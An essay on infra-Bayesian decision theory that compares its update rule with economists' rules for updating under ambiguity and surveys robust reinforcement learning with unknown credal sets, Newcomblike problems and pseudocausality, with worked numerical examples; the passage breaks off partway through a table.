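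The update also depends on the agent's plan. In an example by Diffractor and Vanessa, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". One environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. The other gives 0.5 after tails whatever the agent says, and after heads it gives 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent has no probabilities for which environment it is in. If the coin lands heads and the agent ignores what would have happened after tails, the two answers look equally good, since each gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other.

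The offsets break the tie. If the agent would have said "tails" after seeing tails, that branch contributes 0.5 in the matching environment and 0.25 in the other.

| Planned answer after tails | Worst case for "heads" after heads | Worst case for "tails" after heads |
|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 0.25 | 0 |

The right answer after heads is whatever the agent would have said after tails. To update, the agent must therefore know what it would have done after tails, but it only needs to store one number per a-measure, not the whole tails branch.

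### How much economists had already worked out

The ranking that the infra-Bayesian update produces was known by 1992. Hanany and Klibanoff report that Mark Machina and David Schmeidler defined an agent's preferences after an observation by comparing plans that match the originally chosen plan wherever the observation does not hold. The infra-Bayesian update makes the same comparison, between $f\star g$ and $f'\star g$, if $g$ is the payoff of the chosen plan. Machina and Schmeidler did not combine their definition with sets of priors, and the three tickets show that the result would not in general be a maximin preference over ordinary distributions.

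Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a similar family of update rules in 1993. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) describes how the agent fixes some payoff for the branches that the observation excludes, then ranks its options as if it would have received that payoff there. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured setting this payoff to the best possible prize, because a pessimistic agent would be disappointed that the observation occurred. For preferences that fit both the set-of-priors model and a model with non-additive probabilities, this choice is equivalent to maximum likelihood updating.

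The infra-Bayesian formula also contains two older extensions of Bayes' rule. Let $\nu(A)$ be the lowest probability of an event $A$ over the set, and let $B$ be the observation and $B^c$ its absence. Gilboa and Marinacci give the two formulas

$$\frac{\nu(A\cap B)}{\nu(B)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\nu\big((A\cap B)\cup B^c\big)-\nu(B^c)}{1-\nu(B^c)},$$

the second of which comes from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. For a bet that pays 1 if $A$ occurs, setting $g=0$ in the infra-Bayesian formula gives the first expression, and setting $g=1$ gives the second.

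Hanany and Klibanoff kept sets of ordinary distributions and let the agent discard some of them, depending on the observation, the plan it chose and the options it had. If yellow pays, the most cautious version of their rule keeps only the urns with at least as many black balls as red. They require only that the planned option remain at least as good as the available alternatives, so ties like the one between the three tickets are acceptable. They also prove that any rule that yields sets of ordinary distributions must take the available options into account to meet even this weaker requirement. The infra-Bayesian update, by contrast, needs only the plan's payoff in the branches that the observation rules out. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extended their approach to other models of aversion to uncertainty, and *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple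 Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) supplied algorithms for it.

The table gives the worst-case values of red and black after "not yellow", with the values before the draw in the top row.

| Rule | Red, black if yellow pays 1 | Red, black if yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 0 |
| Full Bayesian | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
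| Hanany and Klibanoff, most cautious version | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 |
| Infra-Bayesian, after rescaling | 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 0 |

Economists already had the ranking, the dependence on excluded branches and the argument that some such dependence is unavoidable. Infra-Bayesianism adds a way to represent the updated belief as another infradistribution, which the agent can update on the next observation or combine with others in a prior.

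### Is dynamic consistency worth having?

Pires holds that preferences after an observation should depend only on what can still happen (consequentialism), and that a cautious agent should discard a distribution only if it is sure the distribution is wrong. She derives full Bayesian updating from these ideas and a weaker link between the agent's earlier and later preferences. If the agent is indifferent between an option and a sure payment after the observation, then beforehand it should also be indifferent between that payment and a plan that gives the option if the observation occurs and the payment otherwise. The urn example satisfies this condition. After "not yellow", the bet on red is worth 1/3, and a plan that pays 1 on red, 0 on black and 1/3 on yellow is also worth 1/3 beforehand. But the condition doesn't stop the agent from paying to avoid information.

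An agent might instead foresee its own reversals and plan around them. Gilboa and Marinacci mention Marciano Siniscalchi's work on such agents, which choose the best plan they expect to carry out. In the urn example, such an agent would refuse to hear the news or pay someone to hold it to the bet on black or yellow. If it can do neither, its guarantee stays at 33 cents, compared with 67 cents for the dynamically consistent agent.

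The choice between the ticket and the 90 cents is harder for defenders of consistency. When yellow pays nothing, the infra-Bayesian agent turns down a sure 90 cents for a ticket whose chance of winning may be one third, to protect a guarantee of 33 cents instead of 30, calculated before the draw. If the urn held equal numbers of each colour, taking the money would have been worth 60 cents beforehand and the ticket 33. A defender can attribute this choice to maximin, since an agent that had to commit before the draw would make it too, but an agent that updates every distribution by Bayes' rule also follows maximin and takes the 90 cents. Someone designing an agent before it has observed anything has reason to prefer the earlier guarantee, but someone who already knows that the ball isn't yellow has much less reason to.

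Consistent updating also preserves any flaws in the original set. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the agent's set contains every prior over the two. The coin lands heads, and the agent bets on the next flip, where a winning bet pays 1. Full Bayesian updating leaves the agent with the same set of priors, so it learns nothing and values both bets at 0.4. Maximum likelihood updating makes it certain of 0.6 after a single flip. The infra-Bayesian agent's choice depends on what it would have won after a first tail. If only bets made after a first head can pay, it bets on tails, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.24, compared with 0.16 for heads. If it would also have bet on tails after a first tail, for the same prize, it bets on heads after a first head, and the whole plan guarantees 0.52.

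*Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) proposes that an agent should keep the conditional beliefs it holds with more confidence and give up those it holds with less. Hill's framework includes full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating as special cases, and he says it avoids their problems with complete ignorance. It needs more than a plain credal set, because the agent must also have degrees of confidence in its beliefs. An infra-Bayesian agent can express something similar with an ordinary prior over several laws. If it gave equal weight to a law with a 0.4 chance of heads and a law with a 0.6 chance, it would update exactly as a Bayesian does, and one head would raise the weight of the second law from 50 to 60 percent.

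## Can a worst-case agent learn which set describes its environment?

So far the agent has started with one set, or with a prior over a few. It could also start with a large class of possible sets and learn from experience which of them describe its environment. Appel and Kosoy prove that in many problems such an agent can eventually earn about as much per round as it could have guaranteed if it had known the true set, without having to identify that set exactly. Their algorithm for problems with many steps is not computationally efficient, however.

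### Learning from a simulator

Most work on robust reinforcement learning instead aims to train an agent in a simulator so that it does well in a real environment that differs somewhat from the simulator. The simulator supplies the nominal model. For each state and action, the designer draws a ball around this model with a shape and radius fixed in advance, so the agent only has to learn the centre of each ball.

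Papers in this line often study sample complexity, the number of simulated transitions an agent needs to find a policy whose guarantee is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. A rough calculation shows what the number depends on. Suppose the simulator draws $n$ next states for each of the $S$ states and $A$ actions, and the ball limits the sum of absolute differences from the nominal probabilities. The estimated centre is then off by roughly $\sqrt{S/n}$ in that sum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can be as high as $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the error in one step's worst case is at most about $\sqrt{S/n}/(1-\gamma)$. Errors from later steps add another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Getting the total below $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about

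$$S\cdot A\cdot n\;\approx\;\frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

simulated transitions, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 10 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and an error of 1 (a tenth of the highest possible value), that is 4 million. Halving the error takes four times as many. Sharper proofs can lower the count, but the radius doesn't appear in this one at all, because the designer has already chosen it.

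More simulated data therefore can't correct a badly chosen set. Suppose a simulator puts the tiger population's yearly chance of extinction without protection at 0.14, and the designer allows an error of 0.06 either way. A million simulated years would confirm the 0.14 and leave the interval at 0.08 to 0.2. If the real chance never rises above 0.09, the agent will keep paying for unnecessary protection.

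Appel and Kosoy point out that most of this work assumes that each set is a ball around some distribution and that the training data come from the process at the centres of the balls. They drop both assumptions. Their examples of such work include even two papers with "online" in their titles, by Yue Wang and Shaofeng Zou (2021) and by Jing Dong and colleagues (2022). An online agent learns while it acts, but in this setting it acts in the nominal process, where nature makes no choices.

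The designer of a household robot might want to drop both. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how the robot's arm moves and how a cup slides, but only a set of distributions fits the behaviour of the people in the house, which may depend on what the robot did to them last week. Drawing a ball around a nominal model of these people requires a good model of them, which the designer lacks. If the robot instead learns in the house, its data come from people whose behaviour keeps changing, so the averages it records may never converge.

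### An early attempt to learn from the real process

Appel and Kosoy mention one earlier paper on robust Markov decision processes in which the agent learns from the process it will be judged on. In *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Lim, Xu and Mannor give the agent an uncertainty set for every state-action pair. For some pairs, nature may pick any distribution in the set at each visit, depending on everything that has happened. Each of the other pairs has a fixed distribution. The agent knows the sets, but not which pairs are adversarial or what the fixed distributions are.

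Treating every pair as adversarial would be safe but needlessly cautious, while treating every pair as fixed can fail badly, as one of their examples shows (with numbers that fit their conditions). A safe action earns 5 per step. A second action leads to a junction, from which nature sends the agent either to a good region worth 7 per step or to a gate. A third action leads straight to the gate, from which nature sends the agent either to the good region or to a bad one worth 0.

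At first nature always chooses the good region, and the agent spends a thousand steps on each of the two risky actions. Nature then makes the junction lead to the gate and the gate lead to the bad region. The agent takes the second action for another thousand steps and earns nothing. In its records, the gate has now led to the good region half the time, so the agent values the gate at 3.5. The junction has led to the good region half the time and to the gate the other half, so the agent values the junction at $(7+3.5)/2=5.25$. That is still more than the 5 it would get from the safe action, so it has had no reason to switch. It has earned 14,000 in total, against 15,000 for the safe action, and longer phases would make the loss proportionally larger. The agent overvalues the junction because it treats the junction and the gate as independent, when nature made both turn bad at the same time.

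Lim and colleagues' algorithm, OLRM, starts by treating every state-action pair as fixed and uses optimistic estimates of its value. After each visit, it compares the values of the states that followed with the values it had predicted. If the total shortfall over $n$ visits exceeds a threshold that grows roughly like $\sqrt n$, it marks the pair as adversarial and plans for the worst case there from then on. Bad luck in a fixed pair rarely pushes the total past the threshold, but a constant shortfall per visit makes the total grow in proportion to $n$, so it eventually crosses. Because the test uses only values, a pair where nature behaves erratically is not marked as adversarial if the agent still earns what it expected.

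Over $m$ episodes of $H$ steps, the agent's total reward is at most about $SH^{3/2}\sqrt{Am}$ below what it could have guaranteed had it known all the fixed probabilities and which pairs were adversarial. This is the same order as for a standard algorithm in a process with no adversarial pairs. But the agent learns little about the sets themselves, only whether each pair has a single distribution or the full set that the designer supplied. In the abstract of a later journal version, Lim and colleagues say that the literature had largely neglected how to find an appropriate description of the uncertainty.

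### Learning against nature itself

In Appel and Kosoy's setting, the agent chooses an action $a$ in each round, sees an observation $o$, and receives a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis $M$ assigns a credal set $M(a)$ to every action. The hypothesis is true if, after every possible history, the distribution of the next observation lies in $M(a)$ for the chosen action $a$. The distribution can therefore change from round to round and depend on what the agent has done. An episodic reinforcement learning problem fits this description if the "action" is the agent's policy for a whole episode and the "observation" is everything that happens in it.

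The best guarantee under $M$ is $V_M=\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)]$. The maximin regret of a learner over $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,T)=\max_{\text{environments consistent with }M}\Big(T\,V_M-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big).$$

A good learner keeps this small for every hypothesis in its class at once. Several hypotheses can be true together, and the learner then has to match the one with the highest guarantee.

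The farmer in the first section has a hardy crop that yields 3 in any year and a thirsty crop that yields 2 in a dry year and 10 in a wet one. Suppose he considers two hypotheses, that anything may happen each year and that each year is wet with probability at least 0.6. The best guarantee is 3 under the first and $0.6\times10+0.4\times2=6.8$ under the second. If each year is in fact wet with probability 0.7, both hypotheses are true, and a farmer with low regret must eventually average at least nearly 6.8, which he can't do by planting only the hardy crop.

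If dry and wet years strictly alternate instead, only the broad hypothesis is true. The farmer can then plant the hardy crop every year with no regret, even though always planting the thirsty crop would have yielded 6 on average.

Comparing the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight would fix this, and is the usual approach in research on adversarial environments. It works well when there are few actions and each round is a single step. For that case, Kosoy reports algorithms whose regret grows like the square root of the product of the number of actions and the number of rounds. In an episode of many steps, however, each policy counts as an action. With two options at each of 30 steps, there are more than a billion sequences of options, and the agent sees only how nature responded to the one it took. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem by Yi Tian and colleagues (2021), who constructed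 robust Markov decision processes in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Lim and colleagues rejected this benchmark for a similar reason, citing a result by Yu and Mannor that even small changes in the transition probabilities can cause large regret against the best stationary policy in hindsight.

### Imprecise bandits and the traffic lights

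Kosoy had studied the problem a year earlier for multi-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and only what it has learned carries over between rounds. In an ordinary stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed unknown distribution of rewards. Kosoy's imprecise bandits replace this distribution with a fixed unknown credal set of distributions over outcomes.

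One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Two roads leave a residential area, one to the beach and one to a cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected traffic on the crossing road is constant, and so is the expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema. The split between the two destinations may change daily with the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves.

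Suppose each cycle of the lights lasts 60 seconds. A driver who arrives at a random time meets a red light of $t$ seconds with probability $t/60$ and then waits $t/2$ seconds on average, so the expected wait is $t^2/120$ seconds. Let the crossing road carry 0.3 units of traffic and the two leisure roads a combined 0.6. The table gives the total waiting time for two settings.

| Red light on the beach and cinema roads | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema |
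|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds and 30 seconds | 9 | 9 |
| 20 seconds and 50 seconds | 6.25 | 16.75 |

The equal setting has the best worst case. If the crossing road carried only 0.1 units, 15 seconds of red on both leisure roads would have the best worst case instead. The city therefore needs to learn the two constant totals, which it can do by counting cars, but it doesn't need to predict the split. Standard bandit methods don't cover this problem. Stochastic methods require a fixed distribution for each setting. Adversarial methods allow the distribution to change, but with infinitely many settings they require the reward to depend on the setting in some regular way. That requirement may fail here, because drivers might abruptly change their plans when a red light gets slightly longer.

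Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a list of hypotheses that it hasn't ruled out and repeats these steps:

1. Among the remaining hypotheses, find the one with the highest guarantee.
2. Play the arm that achieves this guarantee again and again, keeping track of the average outcome.
3. Stop when the average is precise enough to shrink the list substantially.
4. Discard every hypothesis that is too far from fitting the average, and start again.

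The agent is optimistic about which set is true but assumes the worst about what nature will do within that set. With high probability the true hypothesis stays on the list, so the agent aims for a guarantee at least as high as the one the true hypothesis gives. If the outcomes fit the optimistic hypothesis, the agent earns at least that much, even if the hypothesis is false. Otherwise, the agent can shrink the list, and Kosoy shows that this can happen only a limited number of times before the remaining errors hardly matter.

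The resulting regret grows like $\sqrt N$ over $N$ rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. If the gap between the hypotheses is clear enough, regret grows only like $\log N$. The $\sqrt N$ bound is also proportional to the square of the number of dimensions in which hypotheses can differ. Appel and Kosoy later improved this to a bound proportional to the number of dimensions.

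These bounds require each hypothesis to consist of linear equations about the expected outcome, such as "trips to the beach and the cinema add up to 0.6". Inequalities can be much harder to learn. The average outcome must satisfy the true equation, which narrows down the candidates, whereas nature can often choose outcomes that satisfy many inequalities at once. Kosoy constructs a family of problems in $D$ dimensions that comes arbitrarily close to single inequalities, and proves that no algorithm can keep regret on it below the order of $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. For $D=11$ the exponent is 0.8, so halving the average regret takes at least about 32 times as many rounds. For $D=101$ it takes at least about $2^{50}$ times as many, which makes the class practically impossible to learn even though it is easy to describe.

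### When is a class of sets learnable?

The decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses in 2021, measures how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn. In each round, the agent has an estimate of what every action leads to. An alternative hypothesis is dangerous if, when it is true, the agent would earn much less than its guarantee and see nothing to distinguish that hypothesis from the estimate. The coefficient is the regret that remains under the worst alternative when the agent chooses its actions as well as possible, taking both problems into account.

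In the robust version the estimate can be a single distribution $\hat\mu_a$ for each action. Let $\hat r(a)$ be the expected reward under it, and $D^2(\hat\mu_a,M(a))$ the squared distance from the estimate to the nearest distribution in the set $M(a)$. (The distance is the Hellinger distance, which is small when data can hardly tell two distributions apart.) One form of the coefficient is

$$\min_{p}\ \max_{M}\ \Big(V_M-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[\hat r(a)]-c\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\hat\mu_a,M(a))\big]\Big),$$

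where $p$ is the agent's distribution over actions and $c$ is the value it puts on information. An estimate inside $M(a)$ has distance zero, because nature could produce exactly those observations if $M$ were true.

An agent can choose a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky one, which gives 1 or 0. It currently estimates that the risky action gives 1 with probability 0.4. Under one hypothesis, this probability could be anything, so the best guarantee is the 0.5 from the safe action. Under another, it is at least 0.9. If the agent always plays safe, it falls 0.4 short of the second hypothesis's guarantee in every round and never learns whether that hypothesis is true. If it tries the risky action with probability $q$, it loses $0.1q$ in expected reward by its own estimate, but gains information worth $0.155\,cq$, since the squared distance from 0.4 to the interval from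 0.9 to 1 is 0.155. The best choice is $q=2.6/c$. At $c=100$, the agent tries the risky action in 2.6 percent of rounds, and the coefficient is 0.0026.

Regret over $T$ rounds is then at most $T$ times the coefficient, plus $c$ times the total estimation error, plus the total amount by which the estimates overstate the reward. In the example the coefficient is $0.26/c$. If it stayed at that value for every estimate and the total error were at most 10, the best choice of $c$ for 10,000 rounds would be about 16, and the first two terms would add up to about 320, or 0.03 per round. Both terms grow like $\sqrt T$ if $c$ does.

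Appel and Kosoy compute the estimates with an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth, and the market's odds are the agent's estimate. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The bettor for a true hypothesis would reliably profit if the odds kept falling outside its set. Since a bettor's wealth can't exceed the total, the total error must stay small. With 99 percent confidence, it is at most about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and about 19 for a million.

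One more bettor wagers that rewards will be lower than the market predicts. Ordinary learning doesn't need this bettor, but with credal sets the market can overestimate a reward without contradicting a true hypothesis. Suppose that under a true hypothesis an action's average reward is at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the market's estimate stays at 0.9. The estimate lies within the hypothesis's set, so the hypothesis's own bettor has nothing to bet against, and the agent keeps expecting too much. The pessimistic bettor profits until the estimate comes down.

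Appel and Kosoy also prove a partial converse, using a related version of the coefficient defined for a maximum distance $\varepsilon$. If this coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can keep regret below $T^c$ for any fixed $c < 1$. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and good estimates are available, their algorithm achieves such a bound for some $c < 1$. The upper and lower bounds are far apart, though. When the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, their algorithm's regret grows like $T^{3/4}$, ignoring regret from estimation, but they can only rule out regret below about $T^{1/2}$.

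### Robust Markov decision processes with unknown sets

Their main application to reinforcement learning is a robust Markov decision process with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, in which the agent knows none of the sets. There are infinitely many possible sets, and learning them all in detail would be hopeless. Appel and Kosoy show that the agent can replace each hypothesis with a much weaker one, which recommends one action for each state and step, gives a single inequality about what follows, and does not constrain the results of any other action. If the original hypothesis is true, so is the weaker one, and an agent with low regret against the weaker one also has low regret against the original. The agent therefore only has to learn a guarantee for one good action in each state at each step.

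The regret over $T$ episodes is at most about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. The best earlier bound, from Tian and colleagues' work on games between several agents, was about $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$. The new bound grows more slowly with $T$ but faster with the number of states. As written, it is lower once $T$ exceeds $S^7A/H^6$. With 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, this threshold is 40 episodes for 10 states and 400 million for 100 states.

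That comparison makes the new bound look better than it should, because the two bounds use different reward scales. Appel and Kosoy assume in effect that the best guarantee for a whole episode is at most 1, and they note that Tian and colleagues' bound has an extra factor of $H$ because Tian and colleagues don't assume this. With that factor removed, the crossover is at $S^7A$ episodes, which is 40 million in the smaller problem and 400 trillion in the larger one. The table gives both bounds per episode for the smaller problem on the common scale, ignoring constants and logarithms.

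| Episodes | Tian and colleagues | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 400,000 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 40 million | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 billion | 0.02 | 0.01 |

An agent cannot fall short by more than 1 per episode on this scale, so a bound of 1 or more is uninformative. The older bound falls below 1 after about 40,000 episodes and the newer one after about 400,000. An algorithm may do much better than these upper bounds, but neither bound gives a useful guarantee for a robot that will run only a few thousand episodes.

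Lim and colleagues' bound, put on the same scale, is lower than Appel and Kosoy's by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$, or 10 in this example, so it gives the same guarantee after a hundredth as many episodes. This is partly because Appel and Kosoy let the sets vary from one step of the episode to the next. Lim and colleagues' agent also has much less to learn, because it already has the sets and only needs to find out where they apply.

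OLRM also has less to compute. It plans by working backwards from the end of the episode, as in any robust Markov decision process. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm has to search over policies for whole episodes and evaluate each against the hypotheses it has not ruled out, and they say it isn't computationally efficient. Their paper in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory leaves open whether any algorithm can run in polynomial time and still achieve regret that grows like $\sqrt T$ and only polynomially in $H$, $S$ and $A$.

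In 2020, Qiaomin Xie and colleagues found such an algorithm for a closely related problem, zero-sum games in which the learner sees every move its opponent makes. To use it, a robot would have to observe which distribution nature picked at each step, but the robot sees only what happens next.

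## What can infra-Bayesian hypotheses describe that robust Markov decision processes leave out?

A robust Markov decision process fixes nature's options in each state before the agent picks a policy. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can make those options depend on the policy, so they can describe environments that respond to what the agent would do as well as to what it does. Mainstream researchers model such environments too, sometimes with ambiguity sets. Infra-Bayesianism adds a method for rewriting many of these problems as processes with hidden states. This method fails when a wrong prediction could never be detected.

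### Drivers who know how the car drives

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of autonomous cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive driving style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same every day, and careful driving probably works better. But once there are many such cars and they all always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of them. Bell and colleagues cite reports that human drivers already bully timid autonomous cars.

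The following costs per trip, which combine delay and the risk of a crash, are hypothetical.

| Car's style | Others give way | Others push in |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 35 |
| Assertive | 25 | 40 |

If the other drivers' reaction is held fixed, careful driving has a loss 5 lower than assertive driving. But if they push in exactly when they know that the car is always careful, the careful policy has a loss of 35 and the assertive policy has a loss of 25. A robust planner whose sets allow both reactions in every case compares the worst-case losses, which are 35 for the careful policy and 40 for the assertive one, and chooses the careful policy.

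A map from policies to credal sets can represent the difference. Suppose the designers think that 50 to 100 percent of drivers would push in against a careful car, but at most 40 percent would against an assertive one. The worst cases are then 35 for the careful policy and $25+0.4\times15=31$ for the assertive one. The assertive policy has the better worst case as long as the upper limit on the share of drivers who would push in against it is below two thirds.

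A robust model could do the same for a choice this simple by treating the driving style as a single action with its own uncertainty set. With many decisions, there would be too many policies to treat each one as a single action.

### Why ordinary learners take both boxes

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, has the same structure. A transparent box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds \$1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes yields \$1,000 more than taking it alone, yet agents who take only the opaque box ("one-boxers") leave with much more money than those who take both.

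Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities depend on the state, the action and the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, and the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with the same probability. The other box holds 5. One-boxing then earns $10p$ on average and two-boxing earns $10p+5$, while the policy as a whole earns

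$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p.$$

The best policy is to one-box every time, for a reward of 10. But a learner that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns will estimate that two-boxing earns 5 more at every value of $p$. It shifts towards two-boxing and ends up with 5 per round. In the same way, a car that learned from its daily trials would become careful.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner that chooses actions by their estimated values can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided it keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. In other problems, some learners cannot converge to any policy. For example, an agent choosing which of two cities to hide in, when its opponent can predict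 its policy, does best to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate never converges to equal probabilities.

These results depend on the predictor reading the policy. Bell and colleagues point out that if it instead predicts the action with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. One-boxing then earns more on average if the predictor is accurate enough. In earlier experiments in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), standard learning algorithms settled on the action with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem, so reinforcement learning does not always fail there.

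### How nature is made to predict correctly

In an infra-Bayesian causal law, each environment responds only to past actions and observations. To include a predictor, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* puts the predicted policy into the hidden state and lets nature choose the prediction freely. If the agent then acts against the prediction, that history is contradictory and its probability is removed. The remaining probabilities add up to less than 1, forming what is called a contribution. Because the removed history adds nothing to the expected loss, nature usually has no reason to predict wrongly.

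*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* uses an older device, a fictional outcome called Nirvana that gives infinite reward whenever the agent proves the prediction wrong. Kosoy told AXRP that she introduced it as an ad hoc idea. She later found that an empty set of next states has the same effect, because the minimum over an empty set is infinite.

Newcomb's problem hardly needs an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. With a perfect predictor and deterministic policies, the construction gives the same law as an ordinary environment in which an agent that takes one box finds it full. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin and, after heads, asks the agent for \$100. After tails, it pays the agent \$10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The payment after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads, so no single ordinary environment can describe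 the problem, and the infra-Bayesian construction is needed.

Before the toss, the expected payoff is \$4,950 for a policy of paying and \$0 for a policy of refusing. An agent that applies Bayes' rule after the coin lands heads considers only the \$100 loss and refuses to pay. The infra-Bayesian version assigns a loss of 0 to winning \$10,000, 0.99 to no money changing hands, and 1 to paying \$100.

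| Agent's policy | Loss if nature predicts "pay" | Loss if nature predicts "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If nature predicts "refuse" for an agent that pays, the heads branch vanishes and the loss is half of 0.99, slightly less than the 0.5 from a correct prediction. If it predicts "pay" for an agent that refuses, the heads branch vanishes again and tails brings the \$10,000. The correct prediction is therefore the worst case for both policies, so the agent pays.

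The worst-case rule makes the prediction match the policy here. However, whoever writes the hypothesis has already assumed the predictor is accurate by declaring mispredictions impossible. A robust process with hidden states could imitate the device with a fictional state that gives a very high reward whenever the agent contradicts the prediction.

### Predictions that nobody can test

Neither device helps if a wrong prediction keeps the agent out of the situation that would show it to be wrong. In a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether the large box is full before choosing. The large box holds \$100 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full, and the small box holds \$1. Suppose the agent plans to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Nature can wrongly predict that the agent would take both even if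 the large box were full, and so leave it empty. The agent then takes both, earns \$1, and never faces the full box that would test the prediction. This policy should earn \$100, but its worst case is \$1, the same as for always taking both boxes.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls the missing condition pseudocausality. If a distribution over histories is possible under one policy, and a second policy would act the same way in all of those histories, then the distribution must also be possible under the second policy. The perfect predictor in the transparent problem violates this condition because it shows an empty box to only one of two agents who would act identically on seeing it. Kosoy described the condition on AXRP as a rule that the environment may not punish an agent for what the agent would do in a situation with probability zero.

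The condition separates two kinds of traffic problem. Suppose drivers cut in front of a car only if they expect it to yield. If they wrongly expect this of a car that doesn't yield, they cut in and discover their mistake. Now suppose drivers let a car into a queue only if they expect it to let someone else in afterwards. A car that they wrongly distrust never gets into the queue, so it can't prove them wrong. The infra-Bayesian encoding can handle the first problem but not the second.

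A little noise can repair the transparent problem. Suppose the large box is full in 1 percent of rounds whatever the prediction. If proving the predictor wrong earns a fictional reward of $N$, then mispredicting the agent that would take one full box gives it

$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times N,$$

which exceeds the \$100 from a correct prediction only if $N$ is above 9,901. If the box were full by accident only once in a million rounds, $N$ would have to exceed about 99 million. With no accidents, no reward is large enough, not even an infinite one.

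With vanishing histories instead of rewards, a single noisy round is not enough, because a misprediction removes only 1 percent of the probability. But 500 mispredictions would leave only 0.7 percent, so Nature can mispredict only relatively few times, and over many rounds the agent's average loss approaches what it would be with correct predictions. A theorem in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* connects the best policy in the encoding with the best policy in the original problem when pseudocausality holds.

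Kosoy suggested handling the remaining cases by either adding noise to the agent's actions or allowing infinitesimal probabilities, but called both a little hacky. She also considered accepting pseudocausality as a fairness condition, so that an agent would only be expected to solve problems that satisfy it. That seems reasonable for problems with a perfect predictor, since no agent will meet one. It is harder to justify for the queue, where the chance of testing a false reputation may be small enough to make learning very slow.

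A more general kind of hypothesis, called acausal, assigns a set of outcomes directly to each policy, without requiring that the sets come from environments. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that acausal hypotheses can encode any set of policy-dependent environments in which changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect now, if the environments share a bound on that effect. This result covers the perfect transparent problem, but not a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will one-box in every future round. The analysis also assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis, which the paper describes as "cheating, in a sense".

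### A Newcomb test with nothing to learn

Aryal and colleagues ran their infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem with these payoffs:

| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Takes both | 11 | 1 |

The agent one-boxes with probability $p$. A predictor of accuracy $\alpha$ reads this probability and predicts one-boxing at the rate $q=p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha=1$ the rate is $p$, and at $\alpha=0.5$ it is one half whatever the agent does. The opaque box contributes 10 whenever the predictor expects one-boxing, and the other box contributes 1 whenever the agent takes both, so the expected reward is

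$$10q+(1-p)=11-10\alpha+p\,(20\alpha-11).$$

The coefficient of $p$ is zero at $\alpha=0.55$, so the agent should always take both boxes below that accuracy and always take only one above it.

| Accuracy $\alpha$ | Always one box | Always both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
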